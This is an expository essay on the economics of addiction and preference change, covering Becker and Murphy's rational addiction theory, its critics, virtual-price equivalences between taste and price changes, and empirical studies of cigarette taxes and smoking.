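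If the complementarity is strong enough, utility stops being concave and moderation becomes the worst option. Cigarettes next year are worth a lot to someone who smokes heavily this year and little to someone who does not smoke, so she does best to smoke heavily in both years or in neither. The best plan is to stop if the stock is below some critical level and to keep smoking heavily if it is above. A small event that takes her just below that level can therefore make her quit cold turkey. Becker and Murphy conclude that strong addictions end only in this way, and that this does not require a weak will, since the quitter accepts a large loss now for a larger gain later.

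Becker and Murphy also explain why people put off quitting. A smoker may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, looking for a less painful way to stop, and most of these attempts may fail. Becker and Murphy compare heavy smokers who say they want to stop but cannot to single people who say they want to marry but cannot. On this view, both mean they would make the change if they found a way to make its benefits exceed its costs by enough.

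### Announced prices and short-sighted habits

Economists had modelled habits before 1988, but according to *The Effects of Price on Alcohol Consumption and Alcohol-Related Problems*, their models of addiction assumed that consumers ignored the future consequences of their actions. In such a myopic model, a smoker's past smoking affects how much she smokes today, but she doesn't consider how smoking today will affect her in the future.

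The myopic smoker and the planner both smoke more after a period of heavy smoking, but they respond differently to news of a future tax rise. Suppose a government announces in January that it will raise the cigarette tax in July. The myopic smoker smokes as before until July. The planner knows that she will smoke less once the tax rises. Her smoking stock harms her, but it also makes later cigarettes more satisfying. That benefit is smaller if she will smoke fewer of them, so each cigarette before July has a higher full price, and she starts to cut down straight away. The more notice she has, the more her stock will have fallen by July.

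Becker and Murphy present this as a major way to distinguish rational from myopic habits. Testing it on individuals requires at least three years of consumption records for each person. Smith and Tasnádi (2007), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, call it the main empirical prediction of rational addiction theory and say that later studies have largely confirmed it.

In their own paper, Becker and Murphy rely more on health warnings. They cite estimates that by 1975, eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, the new information had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, though the harm to them lay decades ahead. This is good evidence against the view that most smokers ignore the future completely. It is weaker evidence that they plan their whole lives, because smokers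 might also have stopped if they gave the future only a little weight or if their friends had come to disapprove.

Foresight also doesn't require fixed tastes. Suppose a viewer knows that a month of jazz will make her value jazz more because her tastes will change. She can plan for that change just as she would plan for a better ear. If her app announces that its jazz channel will cost more from July, she has the same reason in either case to avoid getting attached to it. Her response to an announced price can therefore be evidence against myopia without showing whether her tastes will change.

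### People who disagree with their later selves

A person can also look ahead and dislike what she foresees herself doing. Suppose a cigarette gives her pleasure worth 6 when she smokes it and does harm worth 10 a year later, and she counts anything not immediate at half its value. A cigarette today is worth 6 − 5 = 1, so she smokes it. A cigarette next month is worth (6 − 10)/2 = −2, so she plans to refuse it. But when next month comes, that cigarette is worth 1, so she smokes it.

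Economists call such preferences present-biased or time-inconsistent. *Cigarette Taxes and Smoking Participation* explains that a naive smoker with these preferences overestimates her future self-control, while a sophisticated one understands her problem and is more likely to refrain. A higher cigarette tax always makes a smoker worse off in Becker and Murphy's model, but a present-biased smoker might welcome one because it could help her follow her own plan.

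Announced prices are much less useful for telling these two models apart, because a present-biased smoker who gives next year half weight still has some reason to cut down before a tax rises. People who pay to restrict their own future choices provide better evidence. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, George Ainslie credits the economist Robert Strotz with first tracing this behaviour to the way people discount the future. He also mentions Alfred Marshall's observation that poor people preferred to buy coal or alcohol in small amounts, at retail prices, rather than keep a cheaper stock at home. Someone with a consistent plan gains nothing by putting alcohol out of her reach. Yuengert, of Pepperdine University, considers the failure to explain such actions the main gap in the rational addiction model.

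Time-inconsistent choice also makes it harder to say whether a preference has changed. In February the smoker would rather not smoke on 1 March, but on 1 March she would rather smoke. Her ranking has reversed, although her menu, information, skill and habits may all be the same. Yet she weighs immediate and later effects by the same rule on both dates. Her preference has changed if the option is defined as "smoking on 1 March", but not if it is defined as "smoking today".

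### Objections and replies

The philosopher Jon Elster has been the theory's main critic. In *Getting hooked* (1999), which he edited with the sociologist Ole-Jørgen Skog, the contributors agree that addicts make choices and respond to incentives, but they reject Becker's further claim that addiction results from rational choice. Evidence that addicts buy less when prices rise therefore does not settle the disagreement.

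Elster's chief objection is that Becker's theories are conceptually incoherent. He made this charge in several works, including *More than Enough* (1997), his review of *Accounting for Tastes*. One way to see the difficulty, though not necessarily Elster's, is to ask which preferences someone uses when she decides whether to become a person with different ones. In the model, she uses *u*(*y*, *c*, *S*), which already ranks life with every possible stock. This makes the model consistent, but it assumes that she can compare life as a devoted jazz listener with life as a football fan before she has heard any jazz.

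In *Rationality, Irrationality, and Addiction*, Skog (1999) raises the more practical objection that rationality requires people at least to act on their preferences, yet addicts often say they would like to stop and then carry on. Becker and Murphy's comparison with single people answers part of this, since someone can sincerely want a result and still find it not worth the sacrifice. It does not explain why an addict would pay to remove an option she could decline. Skog also asks whether all the behaviour that fits the model is of one kind or only looks alike, as sharks and whales do.

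Other critics objected that the theory implied addicts were happy. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because something such as a divorce has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier if someone kept the drug from them. The second claim follows from the assumption that addicts choose what is best for them, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption.

Becker and Murphy also deny that they have merely redescribed changing preferences. They contrast their model with theories in which an addicted and a non-addicted personality fight for control of one person. In their model, a person follows a single plan and consumes more now if she expects to consume more later. This distinguishes the model from theories of inner conflict, but not from a theory in which a person foresees and accepts a change in her tastes.

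The economist Ole Rogeberg (also spelled Røgeberg) has defended the theory against the charge of incoherence but thinks it absurd. In a letter that Gelman (2009) posted on his blog, Rogeberg quotes Becker and Murphy's description of behaviour as part of "a consistent, maximizing plan" and adds, "Yeah, right". In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (Rogeberg 2004), he calls rational addiction theories unfalsifiable and "based on wildly inaccurate assumptions".

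Rogeberg argues that the theory is unrealistic because it assumes people know too much. To decide whether to light a cigarette, a person must know exactly how it will affect all her later stocks, as well as all future prices and social norms, and then work out the best plan for her whole life. Economists defend mathematical models by arguing that even intelligent people reason badly about such complicated trade-offs without them, so Rogeberg finds it odd to assume that ordinary smokers get the trade-offs right.

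He argues that the theory can be made to fit almost anything. By 2004, economists had derived rising, falling, stable, cyclic and even chaotic consumption from theories of this type. Becker and Murphy explain eating binges by adding a second stock. Eating increases both "eating capital", which encourages more eating and fades quickly, and weight, which discourages eating and fades slowly. The person therefore alternates between overeating and dieting. This may be true, but it relies on an unmeasured stock, which weakens any explanation. The prediction about announced prices is easier to refute, but a failure would count against foresight, and an economist could still keep the fixed utility function and raise σ. Becker and Murphy even define rationality to include people who completely ignore the future, though they wonder whether such people should be called rational.

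Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions by arguing that a theory needs only to predict well, so it is enough if people behave as if they were solving the problem it describes. Rogeberg accepts that this can justify using a theory for prediction. But Becker and Murphy also claim to explain addiction and to judge whether addicts are better off, and for those purposes it matters which problem people are really solving. Following Daniel Hausman, Rogeberg remarks that an as-if theory of a car would not help a mechanic fix it when it broke down. He also allows that rational addiction theory might be an idealization close enough to the truth to be useful, but says its defenders would have to show how far its conclusions depend on what it gets wrong, and that they had not tried.

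Many later models drop perfect foresight or perfect self-control but keep the idea that consumption today encourages consumption tomorrow. Smith and Tasnádi find this idea in theories based on uncertainty, self-control problems and cues that trigger craving. They also offer a biological reason for it. Opiates mimic substances the body produces that help guide animals towards good food, so a heroin habit may be a form of learning gone wrong. If they are right, drug use can reinforce itself in someone who never planned it.

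Researchers who publish on rational addiction have mixed opinions of the theory. Melberg and Røgeberg (2010), in *Rational addiction theory*, surveyed academics who had contributed to the literature, partly because policymakers would need to know if contributors regarded it as an intellectual game. Most called the theory a success story that demonstrated the power of economic reasoning, but they also believed that the empirical evidence was weak. Contributors have an interest in thinking well of the theory, so this admission carries some weight. The respondents disagreed about its policy implications and about what kind of evidence would show that it was true. In *Addiction Classics*, Røgeberg (2020) later concluded that the theory succeeded as a contribution to rational choice theory, but that there are good reasons to dismiss it as an explanation of real addiction or a guide to addicts'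 welfare.

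## When a taste change and a price change predict the same choices

A listener buys three jazz recordings in January at 5 dollars each, and four in April at the same price and with the same income. One economist says she has come to like jazz more. Another, following Becker, says her tastes are the same but each recording now has a lower full price, because listening to it also trains her ear, which will benefit her later. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) explain in *Prices versus preferences* that purchases alone cannot show which economist is right, because a change in taste, as they define it, has exactly the same effect on what she buys as a suitable change in prices.

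### Virtual prices

Adams and colleagues split a person's utility into a fixed part and a part that changes:

*u*(*q*; αₜ) = *v*(*q*) + αₜ · *q*.

Here *q* lists how much she buys of each good, and *v* is a base utility function that stays the same. The list αₜ contains a taste shifter for each good in period *t*. If the shifter for jazz is 2, each recording gives her 2 more units of utility than *v* alone would.

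She does best to keep buying recordings until the utility of one more equals the utility she gives up by paying for it. She gives up λ*p*, where *p* is the price and λ is the marginal utility of income, meaning the utility that one more dollar would bring her. If *v*′ is the base marginal utility of a recording, then

*v*′ + α = λ*p*, which rearranges to *v*′ = λ(*p* − α/λ).

The second equation also describes someone whose tastes never changed and who faces a price of *p* − α/λ, called the virtual price. If the listener's taste shift is worth 2 dollars a recording, she buys jazz as if her tastes were unchanged and a recording cost 3 dollars instead of 5.

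Her budget must change too. She actually pays 5 dollars, so if she paid only 3, she would have money left over and might spend it on other things. Adams and colleagues remove this extra money by using a virtual budget, which is what her actual purchases would cost at the virtual prices. Economists first developed this idea to study rationing.

Suppose she has 50 dollars a month and her base utility is *m* + 11*j* − *j*², where *j* is the number of recordings and *m* is the money she keeps for everything else. An extra dollar always adds one unit of utility, so λ is 1.

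| | Taste shifter | Price | Budget | Recordings | Money for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 5 | 50 | 3 | 35 |
| April, if her tastes changed | 2 | 5 | 50 | 4 | 30 |
| April, if her tastes stayed fixed | 0 | 3 | 42 | 4 | 30 |

In Becker's theory, the full price of a recording includes time, skill and effects on the future as well as the market price. The shop's 5-dollar price tag in April therefore doesn't rule out the last row. If each recording trains her ear and so brings her 2 dollars' worth of later enjoyment, its full price is 3 dollars. Her receipts would be the same whether her tastes changed or the full price fell.

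The same reasoning applies when people come to like something less. Adams and colleagues call a campaign that puts people off smoking a "taste-tax", because it changes purchases as a tax would. If cigarettes cost 5 dollars a pack and the value a smoker places on each pack falls by 7 dollars, the last pack she used to buy is now worth −2 dollars to her. Someone would have to pay her to smoke as much as before. The meaningful measure is the amount of money, α/λ, because the size of α alone depends on which numbers the economist chose for the base utility function.

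### Taste changes for one good can explain any purchases

If tastes for every good can shift in every period, the model can fit any data. Adams and colleagues therefore allow tastes to change for only one good, but find to their surprise that this barely limits what the model can fit. They prove in Theorem 2 that if a person consumes a different quantity of that good in every period, shifts in her taste for it can account for any finite set of prices and purchases.

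The theorem relies on a standard test of consistency, the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). A person reveals that she ranks *A* at least as high as *B* if she buys *A* when she could have afforded *B*, or if a chain of such choices leads from *A* to *B*. Under GARP, someone who has revealed this ranking must never buy *B* when *A* would have cost less. Her purchases fit a fixed utility function in which more is better if and only if they pass this test.

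The numbers in the following example come from Varian (1988), in *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*; the goods are invented.

| | Price of a film | Price of a book | Films | Books | Hours of jazz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| April | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In January the viewer spends 5 dollars on films and books, when April's films and books would have cost her 4. In April she again spends 5, when January's would have cost 4. Each time she turns down a cheaper bundle that she chooses in the other month, so her choices violate GARP. Adding jazz at its market price of, say, 50 cents an hour does not remove the violation. In January her whole bundle costs 5.50 and April's would have cost 5.00, while in April her whole bundle costs 6.00 and January's would have cost 4.50.

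Suppose that in January she valued an hour of jazz 60 cents less than she does in April. Relative to her April tastes, the virtual price of jazz in January is 1.10. At that price January's bundle costs 6.10 and April's costs 6.20, so the contradiction disappears. Her growing taste for jazz explains the odd pattern in her purchases of films and books. She turned down April's bundle in January because it contained an extra hour of jazz, which she did not yet like much.

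To prove the theorem in general, Adams and colleagues set the virtual price of jazz so high in each period that any difference in the amount of jazz between two bundles affects their cost more than all their other differences combined. One bundle can then be revealed preferred to another only if it contains more jazz. Since she never consumes the same amount of jazz twice, the bundles can be ranked by how much jazz they contain, so her revealed preferences can't form a cycle. The virtual price can be as high as necessary because the model doesn't limit how much someone may come to dislike jazz.

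Varian had already used this argument for a different problem. He asked what an economist can learn from someone's purchases if the price of one good is missing from the records, and found that the purchases put no restriction on behaviour when the quantity of that good differs in every observation. In this respect, an unknown taste is as damaging as an unknown price. Varian also claimed that a missing quantity has the same effect as a missing price. Van Bruggen (2016), in *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, found a counterexample to his proof and gave a new proof of the claim.

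Theorem 2 has one exception. In periods when the viewer consumes the same amount of jazz, her other purchases have to satisfy GARP among themselves. This happens most often when someone doesn't consume a good at all for several periods. If the viewer watched no jazz in either November or December, a change in her taste for jazz can't explain a GARP violation between her purchases in those two months.

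### Unobserved capital explains just as much

Theorem 2 supports Stigler and Becker's complaint that a change in taste can explain anything. According to Jacobs, Becker had already made this complaint with Robert Michael in 1973, arguing that no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form. But Varian's result also supports the complaint that unrestricted capital can explain anything.

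Varian points out that the variable without a price can be something other than a good, such as a household's size or location, which applied economists often use to allow for differences in taste. Music capital would also qualify. If the viewer's stock of it is different in every period, as it is while she is still learning, a fixed utility function *u*(*x*, *S*) can account for any purchases *x*. Measuring the stock does not solve the problem, because Varian's theorem already assumes that the economist knows the variable's value in each period. The theorem relies on the economist not knowing how much the variable matters.

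Joel Sobel, whom Jacobs quotes, made a similar objection to Stigler and Becker's approach in 2005. He complained that a modeller using it can freely choose how much human capital people have, how they turn goods into commodities, and what the commodities are. Jacobs concludes that the approach in its pure form is practically irrefutable and no improvement on saying that tastes change.

A related equivalence holds for people who plan ahead. Jacobs reports that Frans Spinnewyn showed in 1981 how to turn any model of rational habit formation into one in which past consumption has no direct effect on utility, by redefining prices and initial wealth. Suppose that a coffee drinker plans only for today and tomorrow, and enjoys only the cups beyond what she is used to. Each cup today raises what she is used to tomorrow by half a cup. Coffee costs 4 dollars a cup, so an extra cup today costs her 4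 dollars now and 2 dollars tomorrow for the additional half cup she will be used to. Its full price is 6 dollars. If she begins the first day used to two cups, keeping up this habit costs her 12 dollars before she enjoys anything. With 100 dollars, she plans exactly like someone with no habit who has 88 dollars to spend and faces a price of 6 dollars today and 4 dollars tomorrow.

A person's tastes may change without even a complete record of her consumption showing it. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, compare a naive planner, who ignores coming changes in her tastes, with a sophisticated one, who allows for them. They give conditions under which both would choose the same plan and never revise it, and a utility function with unchanging tastes would also produce that plan.

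### Restrictions that make the theories testable

Economists can test either account only if they limit what it may assume. For the capital account, a natural limit is to calculate the stock from recorded past consumption. This alone has little effect if the stock never takes the same value twice, but with a fixed rate of fading, different histories can produce equal stocks. In the habit stock described earlier, if β is one half, last week's hours count for a half and those of the week before for a quarter. Four hours of jazz last week and none the week before then give a stock of 2, as do none last week and eight the week before. If the viewer faces the same prices and menu after each history but clearly makes different choices, the model is wrong. But a modeller who may pick β afterwards can set it to 0.6, which makes the stocks 2.4 and about 2.9 and removes the contradiction.

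Assuming that people look ahead adds a further restriction, because their choices should then also respond when a future price change is announced. An economist who explained that response by an arbitrary taste shift would have to suppose that tastes happened to change on the day of the announcement. As with cigarette taxes, though, the test provides no evidence against taste changes that people foresee.

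Assuming that tastes change for only one good is useful mainly when the same quantity of that good appears more than once in the data. To make the assumption more informative, Adams and colleagues look for the smallest taste shifts that would fit the data, measured by the sum of their squares. They have applied this method to British tobacco purchases. It finds the least taste change that could explain the purchases if nothing else unobserved affected them, and the actual change may have been much larger. If an unmeasured stock also changed, the purchases might be explained without any taste change.

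Limiting the size of the hidden influence makes either account testable. In the example with films and books, the contradiction disappears only if the viewer's hour of jazz in January had a full cost of more than 1 dollar, so showing that it cost less would refute the explanation. Varian suggests measuring how serious a violation is by the smallest hidden influence that would remove it. When the hidden variable is a personal characteristic, this measure shows how important that characteristic would have to be.

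A stronger assumption is that jazz does not affect how the viewer ranks films against books. Economists call this separability and write it as *u*(*x*, *z*) = *U*(*v*(*x*), *z*), where *z* is jazz and *x* is everything else. If separability holds, no amount of jazz can explain the pattern in the example, and her purchases of films and books violate GARP by themselves. Varian concludes that, because nobody observes everything a person chooses, tests meant to show whether people choose consistently really test whether the recorded choices are separable from the unrecorded ones.

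Stigler and Becker's theory can also rule out some choices if it uses few commodities and economists can measure them. In *A nonparametric characteristics model of the demand for milk*, Andersen, Blow and colleagues (2003) assume that Danish households care about characteristics such as fat content and taste, and not about types of milk as such. This assumption restricts what households would buy when there are fewer characteristics than types of milk. As a simplified illustration, suppose that only fat matters and that semi-skimmed milk has half the fat of whole milk while skimmed has none. Half a litre of whole mixed with half a litre of skimmed is then equivalent to a litre of semi-skimmed, so nobody should buy semi-skimmed when the mixture is cheaper. Fat content is printed on the carton, but nobody can directly observe how much absorption an hour of jazz contains, so an economist who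 explains a viewer's choices by absorption is much less constrained than one who explains milk purchases by fat.

### Fixed functions underneath changing tastes

By the time of *Accounting for Tastes* in 1996, Becker accepted that tastes for goods change. He described them with what he called an extended utility function, which can be written as *U*(*x*, *P*, *S*), where *x* is goods, *P* is personal capital and *S* is now social capital. The function ranks goods at any given level of the two stocks, and this ranking changes as the stocks do, while the function itself stays the same. Becker therefore agrees that the viewer's taste for jazz has changed, and the remaining question is whether something underneath that taste has stayed fixed.

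As with the single function *u*(*v*, *s*) described earlier, a modeller can always construct an extended function that fits, if something about the viewer differed between January and April. But the extended function also makes comparisons that her January and April rankings don't, such as between an evening of jazz with a trained ear and an evening of football with an untrained one.

These further comparisons affect what people do when they can choose their own stocks of consumption capital. If someone pays for a course in listening to jazz, knowing what it will do to her, her choice is evidence of how she ranks life with and without a trained ear. A viewer whose feed gradually trains her ear makes no such choice, so her viewing record shows which videos she picked with each stock but not whether she would have chosen to acquire the larger stock.

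In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) examines the claim that all behaviour maximizes expected utility relative to tastes that are fixed and the same for everyone. He compares three models that differ in what they allow to change. In classical conditioning, only a person's information changes. Jeffrey conditioning also allows her initial beliefs to change, and generalised conditioning allows her fundamental desires to change as well.

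Suppose an evening of football is worth 4 to a viewer, and an evening of jazz is worth 10 if it relaxes her and nothing if it doesn't. In January she thinks jazz has a 30 percent chance of relaxing her, so it is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 and she watches football. By April jazz is worth 6. Perhaps she has learned that the playlist is all slow ballads, which she had always thought had a 60 percent chance of relaxing her. Perhaps, without learning any particular fact, she has become more confident that jazz relaxes her. Or her estimate may still be 30 percent, but she now values a relaxing evening at 20. She chooses jazz in all three cases, but only the last contradicts fixed tastes.

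In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff criticizes a related Bayesian model of Bradley's as unrealistic. He objects that it omits an important way preferences change and ignores relevant information, such as how similar options are and where a ranking is incomplete. Incompleteness matters for a viewer who had no settled ranking of jazz and football in January, because a model that begins with a complete set of desires will describe her first opinion of jazz as a revision.

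Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, also keep something fixed, but they present their theory as one of preference change. In their model, a person ranks options by their "motivationally salient" properties, meaning those that matter to her at the time. A fixed "weighing relation" ranks combinations of properties. In their example, someone choosing between cakes weighs being healthy above being sweet. If only sweetness is salient, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. When health becomes salient too, perhaps after an illness, her preference reverses, though the weighing relation stays the same.

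Dietrich and List's model has the same structure as Becker's extended function, with a fixed ranking underneath and a state that changes. Becker calls the result stable preferences and Dietrich and List call it preference change, so they disagree partly about which layer to call "preference". In Becker's theory, the state is a stock built up by past consumption or by other people, while in Dietrich and List's it is a set of properties that currently motivate the person.

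Dietrich and List address the worry that their theory could explain anything by showing that restricting any one part of it rules something out. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, there are at most 2³ = 8 combinations of them, so a person can't rank options on more than eight levels. Their axioms also restrict behaviour if an analyst knows which properties are salient. If neither of two cakes is organic, someone can't switch from one to the other merely because organic food has begun to matter to her.

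Dietrich and List also argue that economists cannot generally reinterpret such changes as the arrival of new information. Someone who learns by Bayes's rule must already have given some probability to every outcome that now attracts her, so she can't have been unaware of it. She would also never depart from a consistent plan, whereas people sometimes do when the properties salient to them change. In an earlier paper, *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011), they add that properties can stop mattering to people who haven't forgotten them. A poor person who becomes rich may lose interest in how policies affect the poor while remembering everything she knew about poverty. This is a good argument against explaining every change by information, but a weaker one against Becker, who could suppose that her stock of fellow feeling had faded.

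### Whether fixed tastes are only a convention

These results support the charge that fixed tastes, at least in their unrestricted form, are a convention. If a fixed function with a hidden stock can fit any purchases, we learn nothing about a particular person from the claim that such a function exists. The same is true of the claim that her tastes shifted by some unspecified amount.

Dietrich and List (2011) give two readings of their axioms, one as a factual claim and the other as a convention. On the first, salience is a psychological fact that researchers could establish independently of a person's choices, so the axioms could be false. On the second, the axioms are rules for deciding which properties to call salient, so an apparent violation only shows that the analyst listed the wrong properties. Consumption capital allows the same two readings, depending on whether researchers can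 measure it separately from a person's choices.

Some conventions are still more fruitful than others. Milton Friedman defended taking wants as given as a division of labour, in which economists trace the consequences of wants and psychologists explain their origins. His defence allows that tastes change. Stigler and Becker made the stronger claim that research goes better if economists never explain behaviour by changing tastes. Their best evidence is the theory of rational addiction, which led economists to look at announced prices that they might otherwise have ignored. But the theory's prediction about those prices came from assuming that the stock of consumption capital grows by a definite law and that consumers look ahead. An economist who assumed that tastes change by an equally definite law could make predictions too.

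Suppose that in one model capital grows with each hour of listening, while in a rival model the taste for jazz grows with each jazz thumbnail a user sees, whether or not she plays the video. An app could test the two by showing some users jazz thumbnails without letting them play anything. If these users later searched for more jazz than users who had not seen the thumbnails, and the thumbnails had told them nothing new, the listening model would be wrong. Its defender could reply that thumbnails build familiarity, which is also a form of capital. Both sides would then agree that seeing thumbnails leads people to search for jazz, and would disagree only about whether to call the change capital or taste.

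Whether we call the change one of taste or of price still matters to anyone who cares what it did for the person. In *De gustibus est disputandum*, Emmett (2006) imagines how the Chicago economist Frank Knight, who died five years before Stigler and Becker's paper appeared, would have replied to it. Knight had argued in the 1920s that people want better wants, not only the satisfaction of those they have. If a friend persuades the viewer that jazz deserves her attention, Knight could say that she has changed her mind about what is worth wanting. Becker could fit her later purchases by adding the friend to her social capital, but that would not show whether the friend was right about jazz.

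Whether the listener who buys a fourth recording is better off, and by how much, depends on how we describe the change, even though her receipts are the same under each description. By her January utility function, her purchases were worth 59 in January and are worth 58 in April, so she is 1 dollar worse off. By her April function, her April purchases are worth 66 and three recordings would have been worth 65, so buying the fourth makes her 1 dollar better off. If her tastes never changed and the extra 2 dollars per recording is a real benefit from a trained ear, a single function covers both months and she has gained 7 dollars, from 59 to 66.

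## Evidence from purchase records

Purchase records alone cannot distinguish a change in taste from a change in full price, so economists who study them must make further assumptions. Most of this work is on cigarettes. Some studies assume that smokers know about coming tax rises, others that the effects of smoking wear off within a few months, and others that people who move to another state used to shop like the neighbours they left behind. A study is good evidence about preferences only if its assumption is believable.

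### Cigarettes and next year's price

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested the theory of rational addiction on cigarette sales in US states between 1955 and 1985. If utility is quadratic and the effects of smoking fade completely within a year, the theory gives a simple equation for consumption in year *t*:

*C*ₜ = θ₀ + θ*C*ₜ₋₁ + θ*DC*ₜ₊₁ − θ₁*P*ₜ.

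Here *P* is the price and *D* is the discount factor, the weight a smoker gives to next year compared with this year. Last year's smoking raises this year's because it has built up the stock. Under adjacent complementarity, a person who plans to smoke next year has more reason to smoke now, so next year's smoking also enters the equation. For a smoker who ignores the future, the coefficient on *C*ₜ₊₁ should be zero.

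A stressful job could make someone smoke more in all three years, producing the same pattern without addiction. Becker and colleagues therefore used only the differences in past and future smoking that past and future prices could predict. Their test assumes that next year's price is related to this year's smoking only through smokers' plans.

The results supported the theory, and the long-run response to price was almost twice the short-run response. In Becker, Grossman and Murphy's 1990 working paper of the same title, a permanent 10 percent price rise reduced cigarette purchases by 4 percent at first and 7.5 percent in the long run. A 10 percent rise lasting only one period reduced consumption by 3 percent in that period, 1.5 percent in the next and about 0.7 percent in the one before.

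In this model, the discount factor equals the effect one year before a temporary price rise divided by the effect one year after it. These estimates imply a discount factor of about 0.7 / 1.5, or 0.47, so smokers would count next year's pleasures and harms at less than half their value. That is very impatient for people the model assumes are planning their whole lives. According to *I'll never forget my first cigarette* (Demuynck and Verriest, 2012), many studies of this kind have found implausibly high or low discount rates, and some have found negative ones.

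Demuynck and Verriest also discuss *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004), in which Auld and Grootendorst applied the standard method to milk and estimated it to be more addictive than cigarettes. They traced the problem to aggregate data in which each year's figure resembles the last. If people drink 100 litres of milk one year, 98 the next and 96 the year after, the middle figure is exactly half the sum of its neighbours. The equation then fits perfectly with θ at one half and *D* at 1, even though milk has only gone slowly out of fashion. Using prices to predict past and future consumption may not help much if prices also drift slowly.

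Gruber and Kőszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, repeated the cigarette test with data up to 1997 and at first got similar results. But they doubted that smokers could have known next year's price. Of 160 changes in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, legislatures passed only 8 a year or more before they took effect.

Gruber and Kőszegi also suspected that changes in smoking were affecting prices. If smoking falls every year in a state because attitudes are changing, and the legislature keeps raising the cigarette tax to protect its revenue, low smoking this year will be followed by a high price next year even if no smoker looks ahead. When they allowed each state its own trend, or compared yearly changes instead of levels, the effect of next year's price became too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect of next year's tax changed sign. The effect of the current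 price remained, so the data could still show that smokers respond to what they pay.

### Taxes announced but not yet in force

Gruber and Kőszegi also proposed a better test in this paper, which they published in revised form in 2001. They collected the dates when states enacted cigarette taxes and when those taxes took effect. In 68 cases the two dates were at least a month apart, so smokers could have known about the price increase before it happened.

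Cigarette sales are a poor measure of smoking between the announcement of a tax increase and its start, because people stock up. California announced in November 1988 that its tax would go from 10 to 35 cents in January. Sales rose from 6.7 packs per person in November to 8.7 in December, then fell to around 6. Gruber and Kőszegi therefore used US birth records, which cover about 4 million births a year and have included how much the mother smokes since 1989. They estimated that a tax that would raise the price by 10 percent reduced smoking by about 1.8 percent after it was announced but before it took effect, or by 1.5 percent when they allowed for a separate trend in each state.

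This test assumes that nothing else made women smoke less, or admit to less smoking, between the announcement and the tax. Gruber and Kőszegi checked Boston newspapers for anti-smoking advertising before two tax rises in Massachusetts and found none. They also found that shops did not raise prices much in advance. Alaska, for example, enacted a 70-cent tax at the end of May 1997, to start in October. Prices there rose only 4 cents in the third quarter, then 88 cents in the fourth. Women who have just given birth are not typical smokers, and most of the gaps between announcement and tax were three months or less. But the result is good evidence that some smokers look at least a few months ahead.

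Gruber and Kőszegi also built a version of the Becker and Murphy model in which smokers are present-biased, and found that they could not distinguish it from the original with their data. The two models imply different cigarette taxes. Using standard estimates of the value of a life, Gruber and Kőszegi calculate that a pack of cigarettes does its smoker about 30 dollars' worth of harm. In the original model, this harm gives the government no reason to tax cigarettes, because smokers take it into account when they decide to smoke. In the present-biased version, the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher than in the original.

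Gruber and Kőszegi think the present-biased version is more realistic, partly because young smokers predict their own behaviour badly. Of American high school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 percent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 percent of those who expected to quit were still smoking five years later, compared with 72 percent of those who expected to continue. Teenagers with consistent preferences could make the same mistake if they did not know how hard it is to quit.

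Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021), in *Rational addiction and time-consistency*, show why the standard equation can't distinguish present-biased smokers from consistent ones. Suppose a present-biased smoker multiplies the value of everything in the future by a weight *B*, in addition to the yearly discount factor *D*, while a consistent smoker has a *B* of 1. In the standard equation, the coefficient on next year's smoking divided by the coefficient on last year's equals *B* × *D*. A ratio of 0.45 could come from a consistent smoker with a *D* of 0.45, or from a present-biased one with a *D* of 0.9 and a *B* of 0.5.

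They solve this by dropping the assumption that the effects of smoking fade within a year. Past and future prices then enter the equation too, and the ratio of their coefficients is *D* alone. Once *D* is known, the coefficients on past and future smoking show whether *B* is less than 1. The test covers only naive smokers, because sophisticated ones are more complicated to model.

Piccoli and Tiezzi applied the test to a yearly survey of Russian households from 2006 to 2018. In their preferred estimates, based on 4,675 smokers, the coefficients on past and future smoking are 0.407 and 0.399, and those on past and future prices are 0.0309 and 0.0306. *D* is therefore about 0.99, and the test does not come close to rejecting the hypothesis that smokers are consistent. But each price coefficient is only about twice its standard error, so the ratio between them is very uncertain. In their five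 other sets of estimates, next year's price has no clear effect. The test could easily have missed a good deal of present bias.

### Habits and lasting differences between people

All of these studies need to establish whether past smoking itself affects present smoking. The alternative, which Heckman called spurious state dependence, is that some people are more inclined to smoke than others.

Suppose half of all shoppers buy Brand A nine times out of ten and the other half buy it one time out of ten, whatever they bought before. When their receipts are pooled, people who bought Brand A last week buy it again 82 percent of the time, while people who bought something else buy it only 18 percent of the time. The 64-point gap looks like a strong habit, although no purchase affected another.

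One remedy is to subtract each person's own average and ask whether she smokes more than usual after a year in which she smoked more than usual. In the Russian data, Piccoli and Tiezzi find a coefficient on last year's smoking of 0.395 without this step and −0.017 with it, as if past smoking had no effect. But when there are only a few years of data per person, the subtraction biases the coefficient downward, because a heavy year raises the person's average and makes the following year look light by comparison.

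Piccoli and Tiezzi therefore prefer a method that uses smoking from several years earlier to predict last year's. It gives a coefficient of 0.379 on the same observations. The method assumes that lasting traits such as genes and family background are unrelated to how a person's smoking changes over the period. This would be false if people who are heavy smokers by nature also cut down faster as taxes rose. Piccoli and Tiezzi's statistical test rejected the assumption for this estimate, but not for their preferred estimate of 0.407, which controls for traits such as age and education. So the estimated effect of each cigarette smoked last year ranges from zero to about 0.4 of a cigarette this year, depending on what the researcher assumes is constant about a smoker.

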